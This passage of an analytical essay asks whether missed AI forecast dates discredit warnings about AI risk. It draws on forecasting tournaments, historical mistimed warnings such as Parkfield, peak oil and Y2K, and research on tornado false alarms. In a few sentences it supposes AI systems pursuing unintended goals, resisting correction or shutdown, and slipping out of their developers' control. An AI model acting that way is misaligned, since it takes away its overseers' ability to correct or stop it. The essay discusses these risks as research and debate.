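### Predicting what other people will say

Two years before the follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The institute calls this predictive ability "intersubjective accuracy". The result seemed to favor the sceptics.

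*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, notes that debates about the distant future tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. The measure helps because organizers can score a prediction about other people's opinions immediately. But the score depends only on what those people think. If the median participant puts a risk at 1%, someone who privately believes 10% and someone who privately believes 0.1% both get full marks for predicting a median of 1%, whatever the true risk is.

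Superforecasters did better on this measure because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, so some may just have known what their friends would say. That cannot fully explain the pattern, because it also held among the experts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people strongly convinced of AI risk expected other participants' long-range estimates to be higher than they were. This is evidence that they judge other people poorly, and perhaps weak evidence that their judgment is poor in general. But a general weakness should also have made their short-term forecasts less accurate, and the follow-up found no sign of that.

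The same researchers noticed that these participants gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when results are less likely to embarrass them. That could be true of confident sceptics too. The pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come only with AI far stronger than any that existed in 2024. Karger made a similar point in the interview, saying that the start of an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line.

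### What later questions could settle

The next group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Someone who trusted the two groups equally should put 90% of their trust in the experts if Bostrom does affirm it, but only 52% in the superforecasters if he doesn't.

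The 2030 results will also allow a more direct test of the track-record argument, one that doesn't require knowing how dangerous AI is. The institute plans to check whether the forecasters who were most accurate about 2024 are also the most accurate about 2030, and later about 2050. If their accuracy does not last even six years, it is a poor guide to who will be right about 2100.

The institute's LEAP panel could produce results sooner, because it poses new questions every month. If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores on 38 questions, it would account for more than half with four times as many equally independent questions. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as about 0.23 instead of 0.15. Sarma and colleagues suggest that following the same people over time may also identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think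 About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it is keen to find the most accurate panelists and "see what they believe about other topics", but it does not appear to have published such a comparison by early December 2026.

If the institute scored questions as they resolved, people who expect fast progress would look more accurate than they are, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can only be settled early if it does happen. For example, Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That happened in September 2026, when OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported, so the institute could already give credit to the panelists who were most confident. It can avoid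 this bias by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed.

Some LEAP questions have the same weakness as the measure of intersubjective accuracy. *A major flaw* (2025) quotes one that asks what percentage of panelists will say, at the end of 2030, that progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. A panelist could answer it well by understanding the other panelists rather than AI.

Questions about harm would be a better test, because long-term danger depends more directly on how much damage AI does and how governments respond than on benchmark scores. In the panel's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about losses from cybercrime, which the median expert expected to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. It also asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median forecast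 was a 50% chance by 2030.

Superforecasters have also become less sceptical about AI's progress since the tournament. In 2022 they expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts did. In 2026 the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, though the two surveys used different definitions and different people. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among 264 panelists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as experts did. If the institute repeats its questions about catastrophe, it could check whether the panelists who raised their ratings most also became more worried.

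## Mistimed warnings in other fields and what became of them

Hardly any long-range AI forecasts have reached their predicted dates, so we cannot yet learn from them what happens to a danger after its date has passed. Other fields have well-known warnings whose dates passed years or decades ago. In some cases the danger was real but came late, and in others the process that was supposed to cause the disaster stopped.

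### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield is a tiny town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near it in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come around the start of 1988, give or take 5.2 years. The US Geological Survey and the state of California installed many instruments in the area to record it.

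The two sides of the fault slide past each other steadily northwest of Parkfield, but near the town a patch about 25 km long is stuck. Strain builds up in the rock until the patch gives way. Bakun and Lindh assumed that the patch fell 2.8 cm further behind each year and caught up by 60 cm in each earthquake, which gives an interval of 60 ÷ 2.8, or about 21 years. Their model allowed earthquakes to come early but not late, and they suggested that a smaller shock had set off the 1934 earthquake a decade too soon. They left that earthquake out of the calculation.

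By the end of 1992 there had been no earthquake. *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993), a review for the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, concluded that the model was too simple and that the prediction should have included the chance that the model was wrong. Suppose Bakun and Lindh had put that chance at 30%, and had thought that an earthquake was 10% likely each year if the model was wrong. They would then have given about an 84% chance of an earthquake by the end of 1992 instead of 95%, which raises the chance of a miss from 5% to about 16%.

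The danger looked much the same as before. According to NEPEC, the fault had accumulated about as much strain as the previous earthquake had released, and most estimates put the chance of another at around 10% a year. At that rate, the fault had a 29% chance of holding for at least another 11.7 years. It held for that long, until a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck on September 28, 2004.

Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the earthquake broke the section of fault that scientists had expected, but that instruments detected no warning signs beforehand and the simple models of earthquake timing had failed. Two years before the earthquake, Stanford University's *Study casts doubt on validity of standard earthquake-prediction model* (2002) described a test of one such model by the geophysicists Jessica Murray and Paul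 Segall. Based on the measured strain, the model implied that the earthquake should have come between 1973 and 1987.

Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake did not vindicate the prediction, because it differed in character from the predicted one and was likely anyway under a simple model of chance. If such earthquakes struck at random once every 22 years on average, there would have been an 82% chance of at least one between 1966 and the date of the 2004 earthquake. This is a strong objection to the theory that Parkfield's earthquakes keep a regular schedule, but not to the warning that the fault would break again, which the measured strain supported the whole time.

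### The Himalayan glaciers

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) traced the claim to a World Wildlife Fund report, which cited a news story about an unpublished study that did not give the 2035 date.

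The next sentence of the IPCC's report also contained the year 2035, and seems to have come from a 1996 paper, which predicted that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by 2350. Someone had apparently copied 2350 as 2035. Cogley and colleagues calculated that to vanish by 2035, the Himalayan glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999.

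A reviewer had noticed two of the paragraph's errors before publication, but nobody corrected them, according to Yale Climate Connections (2010). In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) said it regretted not applying its own standards of evidence to the paragraph, but it stood by its broader conclusion that glacier losses would speed up during the century.

Later measurements support that conclusion. Azam (2026), in *HKH Glacier Outlook 2026*, found a net loss of ice in 270 of 302 annual measurements from 38 Himalayan glaciers. The average annual loss was equivalent to a layer of water 31 cm deep before 2000 and 66 cm deep since. The earlier figure is uncertain by 34 cm either way, so the loss may not have exactly doubled, but the acceleration is statistically significant. ICIMOD, an intergovernmental research center in Kathmandu, reports in *Hindu Kush Himalaya glaciers losing ice at double the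 rate since 2000* (2026) that the wider region lost 12% of its glacier area and 9% of its ice between 1990 and 2020. Nearly all of the glaciers will still exist in 2035.

The copying mistake was some evidence about how carefully the IPCC checked its work, so readers had reason to look harder at its other claims. They could compare its claims about glaciers with measurements. The mistake was not evidence about how fast the ice was melting, because a copying mistake is about as likely whether ice is melting quickly or slowly.

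### The famines of the 1970s

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened the first edition of *The Population Bomb* (1968) by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. The revised edition extended the period to "the 1970s and 1980s", although he still expected at least ten million people to starve in each year of the 1970s.

Population in poor countries was doubling every 20 to 35 years, and Ehrlich argued that food production fell a little further behind each year. He thought larger harvests would only provide "a stay of execution" unless countries also controlled their populations. Birth rates had fallen in rich countries as they industrialized, but he saw no sign of this in poor ones. He compared optimists who welcomed every drop in birth rates to someone who expects spring because December 22 is two degrees warmer than December 21.

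Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people in the 1970s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice, grown with more fertilizer and irrigation, raised harvests faster than population grew. The world's farmers now get more than twice as much grain from each hectare as they did in 1968. Birth rates fell too, from about five children per woman to a little over two. Ehrlich was right that the population would grow a lot, since it has more than doubled, but wrong that food could not keep up.

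Ehrlich never accepted that *The Population Bomb* had been too gloomy. In a 2009 article, he and his wife Anne wrote that its most serious flaw may have been that it was "much too optimistic about the future", and pointed to environmental threats it had underestimated, such as climate change. Those threats are real, but the forecast that failed was of famine in the 1970s, and someone can worry about what modern farming does to soil and water and still count that forecast as wrong.

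After Ehrlich's death, a tribute in a leading scientific journal called him a visionary. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects that his vision included pressing India to sterilize men who already had a certain number of children. A wrong date matters a great deal when people use it to justify such measures. If famine is certain within a few years, there seems to be no time for schools and clinics to bring birth rates down gradually, as they later helped to do in many countries.

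A related forecast came due in November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues predicted that the world's population would race toward infinity on November 13, 2026, as DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls. They thought technology would keep people fed, so that their descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead. Their formula, slightly simplified, was:

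population = 179 billion ÷ years remaining until late 2026

The formula gives about 4.9 billion people for 1990, close to the actual 5.3 billion, but 26 billion for 2020, more than three times the actual figure. It was based on the idea that a larger population invents more and therefore grows faster. It fitted the data for 30 years after publication and then failed, because people who grew richer chose to have fewer children. The original *AI 2027* timeline model also contained a curve that reached infinity on a finite date. A good fit so far is weak evidence that such a feedback loop will continue.

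### Peak oil

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that oil production in the United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He reasoned that production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and that total production can't exceed the amount of recoverable oil. He put the peak around 1965 if that amount was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Production was growing so fast that a third more oil would delay the peak by only five years.

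American production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Then companies learned to extract oil cheaply from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock with high-pressure water. Production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert had also expected world production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. The world produced about twice that much in 2000, and production has grown since.

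Oil is finite, so production will peak for good at some point, perhaps because people stop wanting it. But Hubbert's warning was about scarcity, and it treated the amount of recoverable oil as fixed when it depended on technology and price. Someone who checked the forecast in 2000 would have found that it had the date of the American peak right and that production had mostly fallen in the 30 years since, and could reasonably have concluded that the theory was proved. If superhuman AI arrives in the year someone predicted, people will be tempted to trust the rest of that person's theory for the same reason.

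### The year 2000 bug

For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read the year 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of errors in bills and pension payments, and some people feared that power grids would fail and planes would crash. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and because the calendar fixed the date, nobody could say that the disaster was merely late.

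Either the repairs had worked or the danger had been exaggerated. The best evidence for exaggeration is that Italy, Russia and South Korea started late or spent comparatively little, and none of them had a major breakdown. The economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 article on the Y2K scare that organizations and countries that had mostly ignored the problem fared about as well as those that had spent heavily on it.

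Other factors complicate this comparison. Some of those countries depended less on computers. Late starters could copy repairs that others had worked out, and everyone used commercial software that its makers had fixed. The bug could also do harm where people missed it. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months in 2000, so more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

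Suppose that countries that did little had a 30% chance of having so few problems if the danger was serious, thanks to other people's repairs, and a 90% chance if it was exaggerated. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give exaggeration a 75% chance. These figures are guesses, but they show why the lack of problems in Italy is stronger evidence of exaggeration than the lack of problems in the United States, where we would expect few problems under either explanation.

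People who act on a warning can prevent the disaster it predicted. When no disaster follows, we learn little about whether the warning was right, unless somebody ignored it or investigators can test the cause directly. Engineers could test for the year 2000 bug by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing which programs failed. These tests proved the bug was real, but they could not show how far failures would spread from one company to the next.

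Superintelligence would have no equivalent of Italy, because if one developer lost control of it, people everywhere would be in danger, including those whose governments had prepared. A partial substitute is to train AI models with and without a given safety method and compare them in contained trials. If the models without it behave just as well, the method was not what kept people safe. If they behave much worse, the people who insisted on the method deserve some of the credit for years without a disaster. This comparison would work only for models weak enough to test safely.

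### C. P. Snow's ten years

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that if the nuclear powers failed to restrict their weapons, China and several other states would have nuclear bombs within six years at most. Within ten years, he said, "some of those bombs are going off". He called this a certainty, whereas an arms agreement that somebody might break was only a risk.

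China tested a bomb in 1964, well within Snow's six years, but by 1970 probably only one other new country, Israel, had acquired one. No nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since he spoke. The powers partly met his condition by banning all but underground tests in 1963 and agreeing on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. But the arms race went on, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. So Snow could say that people had heeded part of his warning, but not that they had done what he asked.

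Ten years without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident were strong evidence against his certainty. If "certainty" meant 99%, that outcome was 90 times as likely under a rival forecast that gave a 10% chance of an explosion. But the record since then is compatible with the rival forecast's milder concern. If the chance of an explosion were 1% a year, there would be a 52% chance of getting through the 66 years since 1960 without one. If it were 0.1% a year, the chance would be 94%. The likelihood ratio is only about 0.55, so the absence of an explosion is weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. The difference matters, because at 1% a year an explosion within the next century is more likely than not.

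Near misses provide better evidence. Four weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons-safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The incident showed that the risk of an accident was more than theoretical, though it was not evidence for Snow's date.

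### What the surviving warnings had in common

At Parkfield and in the Himalayas, scientists could measure the cause of the danger without relying on any date. Strain kept building in the rock at Parkfield, and the Himalayan glaciers kept losing ice, after the predicted dates had failed. The reasons for the errors also left the cause intact, since the fault held for longer than expected and the year 2035 was a copying mistake. Ehrlich's date, by contrast, failed because food production had overtaken population growth.

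| Warning | Could people measure the cause? | What happened to the cause | Why the date failed | Core concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkfield earthquake | Yes, as strain | It kept building | The fault held longer | Survived |
| Himalayan glaciers | Yes, as lost ice | It grew stronger | A copying error | Survived |
| Mass famine | Yes, as food and population | It reversed | Yields rose and birth rates fell | Failed |
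| Peak oil | Partly, as known reserves | It reversed in the US after 2008 | The US date held, but shale ended the decline | Mixed |
| Year 2000 bug | Yes, by changing clocks | People repaired much of it | Repairs, exaggeration or both | Disputed |
| Nuclear explosions | Partly, through near misses | It grew, then shrank | Restraint, luck or a low risk | Open |

These features are easier to recognize in hindsight. In 1968 Ehrlich could also point to measurements moving in the direction he feared. Hubbert's theory looked sound for nearly four decades after the American peak. A warning whose cause has reversed should lose most of its force, but a cause that has held up so far can still reverse. Six well-known cases can't show how often mistimed warnings turn out to be right.

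The growth of AI capabilities meets this standard fairly well. People can measure it without forecasting a date, and in 2026 it has mostly matched or exceeded what forecasters expected. If AGI arrives two years late while AI keeps improving, the missed forecast will be a lot like the one at Parkfield.

The danger from AI is much harder to measure than strain on a fault. The equivalent of strain would be a growing tendency of capable AI systems to pursue goals their makers did not intend and to resist correction. Researchers have found some worrying behavior, but language models have also become easier to control, and researchers have no agreed way to combine such findings into one measure. Geologists also knew how much strain the 1966 earthquake had released, whereas nobody knows how much misbehavior in today's AI would make superintelligence deadly.

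LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* compares the experiment to a man waiting for a late bus. The comparison works because similar earthquakes had struck Parkfield six times before. AI also differs from Parkfield in this respect, since superintelligence has never arrived and there is no record to show that it will come or what it will do.

The reason for a missed AI date would therefore matter more than the length of the delay. If companies ran short of chips, the case for danger would be unchanged, just as the earthquake risk was unchanged when the fault did not slip. If adding computing power stopped making AI more capable and nobody found another method, the expected route to superintelligence would be closed, and the warning would be in the same position as Ehrlich's. The danger could also decline while AI grew more capable, if methods for controlling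 AI improved faster than AI itself. Anyone who expects such methods only to delay the danger should say what evidence would change their mind, which Ehrlich did not do when he dismissed falling birth rates.

People who warn about AI should also avoid claiming too much when something bad does happen. Jackson and Kagan complained that the Parkfield prediction was so vague in important respects that a chance event could easily match its general description. If a faulty AI system crashed a power grid and 50 people died, that would be the kind of disaster the LEAP panel thinks likely by 2050, but it would not show that superintelligence will kill everyone.

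### Why surviving so far proves little

Critics sometimes argue that people have often predicted the end of humanity and have always been wrong. That is true, but nobody would have been alive to record a correct prediction. If 1,000 civilizations each built a technology with a 50% chance of killing everyone, about 500 would survive, and their historians would all record the warning as a false alarm. If the chance were 1%, about 990 would survive, and their historians would record the same thing.

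Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. They argued that it leads people to underestimate the likelihood of disasters that would have left no observers, because such disasters cannot appear in their past.

Philosophers dispute how much of the evidence this removes. In an example by John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and every shot misses. Although he could not have observed his own death, he would be foolish not to suspect they missed on purpose. Similarly, someone who knew their civilization was about to face a danger could treat its survival as evidence that the danger had been small.

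Even if survival counts in full, it is strong evidence only against very large risks. The chance of surviving a single danger is 90% if the risk is 10%, and 99% if the risk is 1%. Someone who thought those two risk levels equally likely should, after surviving, lower the probability of the 10% level only from 50% to about 48%. Surviving many separate dangers of the same kind would be stronger evidence, but there has been a serious case that a technology could cause extinction for only a few technologies.

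Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so people would be alive today whether it would be safe or deadly. This problem with using survival as evidence is simpler than the puzzle about observers and does not depend on it. It also does not apply to nuclear weapons, which have existed throughout the 66 years since Snow's speech.

Events that people can survive and record are more informative. If an AI system resisted shutdown for a week before its developers regained control, that would be evidence of the danger from AI, as the accident over North Carolina was for nuclear weapons. If AI became far more capable and outsiders were free to look for problems, a long period without any such event would be evidence that the danger is smaller than many people fear.

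## Whether missed dates cost warnings their public credibility

A forecaster who gave the AI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date deserves to lose much less trust when the date passes without it than one who gave it 95%. But a listener who remembers only the year may lose equal trust in both. How much trust people actually lose is an empirical question, and much of the research on false alarms concerns weather warnings.

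### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms have been more common. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with casualty figures from 1986 to 2004, comparing areas by the share of warnings that were false alarms while holding other factors constant. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, they found 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

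Casualty figures cannot show whether anyone ignored a warning, so for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 storms and asked what they had done. They estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. But most people had little idea what the ratio was. On a scale of 1 to 10, 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although the true ratio was above 50% in most places. It would be odd for people to react so strongly to something they had not noticed, so counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects how people respond.

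Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more false alarms. In the surveys, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning after a false alarm, though they may not do what they say.

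These surveys were probably large enough to detect an effect as big as Trainor's. But respondents might have struggled to remember the tornadoes they were asked about, while Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent one. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) also suggests that errors matter when people notice them. In its regional survey, people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

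### Experiments with a known record

In an experiment, researchers can control how often warnings fail. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to run a company that salts icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Salting therefore saves money on average whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, so a good adviser will often recommend it on nights that turn out mild.

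One group received 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms, and another received 56, of which 38 (68%) were false alarms. The second group followed the advice less often and earned less, though the effect was moderate. Telling people the probability of freezing improved compliance more than reducing false alarms did.

The students who stopped listening were wrong if they counted every mild night as an error by the adviser. An AI forecaster who recommends preparing for a 20% chance of early arrival will face the same reaction, because even if the forecast is right, there is an 80% chance that the AI won't arrive early.

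People can also lose too little trust. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave 2,000 British residents 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons. Participants lost the points if the season was extreme and they had not bought protection. For nine seasons, some participants received accurate forecasts, some received too many warnings and others too few. In the tenth, everyone received an accurate forecast.

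| Earlier forecasts | Average offer for protection after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 349 points | 202 points |

The false alarms reduced offers after a warning by only 25 points. In the first nine seasons, an extreme season followed about 75% of the warnings in the accurate group but only 42% in the group that received too many warnings. Someone who judged warnings by that record alone and wanted the highest average payoff would have offered about 373 points in the first group and 211 in the second. Participants had reason not to cut their offers that far, since nine seasons is a short record and they could also see each forecast's stated probability, but they still lost much less trust than the record could have justified.

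### When the disaster has never happened

Carnation, Washington, lies below a dam whose warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." The dam has never failed, so residents have no true alarms to weigh against the false ones. People in tornado country have some true alarms, because a tornado follows about one warning in four.

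The public is in Carnation's position with warnings about superintelligence. Predicted dates can pass repeatedly without the AI arriving, but the public has never seen one of these predictions come true. If one did, and the AI was as dangerous as warned, people might have no chance to learn from it and take the next warning more seriously.

A tornado warning expires within hours, and the danger has usually passed by then. When a predicted date for advanced AI passes without its arrival, the AI may be closer than before. Someone who has learned from weather warnings that an expired warning means safety could relax at the wrong time.

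The public may also blame everyone who warns about AI for one person's missed prediction. The National Weather Service issues all the tornado warnings, so it is responsible for any false alarms, but AI warnings come from many people. Someone who stopped listening to Russell because of Musk's missed date would be blaming Russell for Musk's mistake.

How people explain a false alarm could also affect the credibility of later warnings. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it, and one person said that the forecasters "lied to us". Someone who thinks AI companies invent early dates to attract investors will probably see a missed date as the second kind of false alarm.

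Because of these differences, we can't use the size of the tornado effect to estimate the effect for AI. Researchers could measure that directly by giving everyone the same warning about AI, but first telling a randomly chosen half that the speaker had previously predicted a date and missed it. Telling some of that half that the speaker had given the earlier prediction a 30% chance, and others that it was 95%, would show whether people forgive the less confident forecast more readily.

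Officials' reaction to GPT-5 is weaker evidence. After its launch, two White House advisers dismissed the warnings in posts that Kokotajlo called "deranged and/or dishonest" in the article that Obsolete excerpts. Other people interviewed for the article worried that the reaction in Washington to the disappointment with GPT-5 would endanger new AI laws. But neither adviser is known to have supported the warnings before, so their posts don't show that the disappointment changed anyone's mind.

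### The title "AI 2027"

People who take the danger from AI seriously disagree about whether to put a year in a title. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky wrote that the title "AI 2027" was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of "more cooperative actors". He had not complained at the time because he expected complaining to have no effect.

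One of the scenario's authors answered that the team would probably have changed the title if he had. The author had argued for the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Someone else in the discussion thought the alternatives would have attracted less attention, and that the chosen title did more good than harm if readers came away understanding the danger.

Habryka argued that people who believe powerful AI is coming soon should say so "loudly and publicly", so that others can correct them if they're wrong and act with enough urgency if they're right. A member of the AI Futures Project agreed. This is a good argument for publishing the forecast, but a weaker one for putting a year in the title, because critics could have checked the same probabilities without it.

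The AI 2027 team thought AI would probably advance more slowly than in its scenario, so it could foresee that the title was likely to look too early. A team member pointed out that the website said the scenario was not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, but many people who hear the title will never read the website.

Another commenter thought the timelines were too aggressive but was not worried about the title. The commenter argued that nobody will hold the title against the authors if, by the end of 2027, nobody still thinks AI is on track to remain a "normal technology", and that calling it "AI 2029" would not have helped if people still think so.

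The first half of this argument looks stronger now than when the commenter made it in December 2025, because AI has since solved famous mathematical problems and sped up AI research at Anthropic. The second half is less convincing, because with a later year in the title, critics would have had to wait two more years to call it wrong. The argument also leaves out a likely middle case, in which AI is plainly extraordinary by the end of 2027 but not superintelligent. Informed readers might then be impressed by how close the scenario came, while people who knew only the title might call it a false alarm.

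### Marcus's own goal

Marcus thinks warnings of imminent AGI have already done harm, even before any cry-wolf effect. He calls them an own goal because people who wanted to slow AI down said language models would soon transform the world, which gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the models were vital to the nation.

Marcus's example is the dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human control. Hegseth then turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that hype about AGI was part of the reason Hegseth pushed so hard.

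Marcus also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when true AGI arrives. People would then stop believing claims about both AI's power and its danger, whereas in the Hegseth case an official supposedly believed the claim about its power and ignored the claim about its danger. A single warning could cause the Hegseth kind of harm before its predicted date and the cry-wolf kind after it.

There is little evidence for the first harm. Company leaders were making similar predictions to larger audiences, so it is hard to say how much the warnings added. A defense department also has reasons to want AI that can write software and analyze intelligence, whatever anyone predicts about AGI. Marcus has a stronger case that talk of distant catastrophe can draw attention away from present problems such as cybercrime and fake pornographic images, although he doesn't measure how much.

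His fear of a cry-wolf reaction is reasonable, but it assumes the dates will prove too early. If AGI arrives within a few years, reassuring people will have been the harmful mistake. In the British experiment, unannounced disasters made people more cautious in later seasons, but a disaster caused by superintelligence might leave people no later chance to be cautious.

### Ranges, probabilities and conditions

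One way to avoid both mistakes is to be less definite. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* supports work on AI safety, but expects the effective altruism movement to suffer "some credibility costs" for overestimating how near AGI is. The commenter wants people to stress their uncertainty again, as they did before ChatGPT, and to argue that even a 10% chance justifies the work, but also worries that this modesty could weaken the warning if AGI does come soon.

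Experiments suggest that stating a probability need not weaken a warning. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a game in which players could pay to avoid a possible loss. Recommendations without probabilities were better at persuading players to stick with what they would have done without a forecast, while probabilities were better at persuading them to do something different. This was because recommendations to change course sounded falsely certain when given without a probability, and false alarms reduced their influence more. Giving both kept most of the advantages of each.

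AI forecasters also revise their figures every few months, which could confuse people. *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar problem by showing 489 students seven updates for each of 40 simulated storms. Students trusted the forecasts most and made the best decisions when the updates gave a percentage chance of a tornado. They trusted color codes least.

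Neither experiment tested a warning that depends on a capability threshold, and both used dangers that players met many times. For AI, each way of stating the warning carries different risks:

| Warning | If the AI comes later than expected | If the AI comes sooner than expected |
|---|---|---|
| A single year: "2027" | It looks like a false alarm, even if the speaker meant only the most likely year | People who planned for that year are unprepared |
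| A range: "between 2027 and 2050" | Critics may quote only the early end, but the range has not failed until 2050 | People who planned for the middle of the range are unprepared |
| A probability: "25% by the end of 2027" | The speaker gave this outcome 75%, but many people will remember only the year | People may have heard 25% as "it won't happen" |
| A condition: "once AI can do a research team's work" | No date has failed, but people may lose interest | The warning still applies, but people may have too little time to act on it |

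A speaker can combine the last two with a recommendation: "There is a 25% chance that AI will be able to do a research team's work by the end of 2027. Building an inspection agency takes four years, so governments should start now." If 2027 ends without such AI, that does not make the recommendation foolish, just as a mild night does not make it foolish to have salted the road when ice was possible.

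The road company, though, also had freezing nights, when salting saved it $5,000. Governments may prepare for superintelligence for years without it arriving, so a forecaster should tell them in advance how many such years to expect. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is about a 60% chance that it won't arrive in the first ten years.
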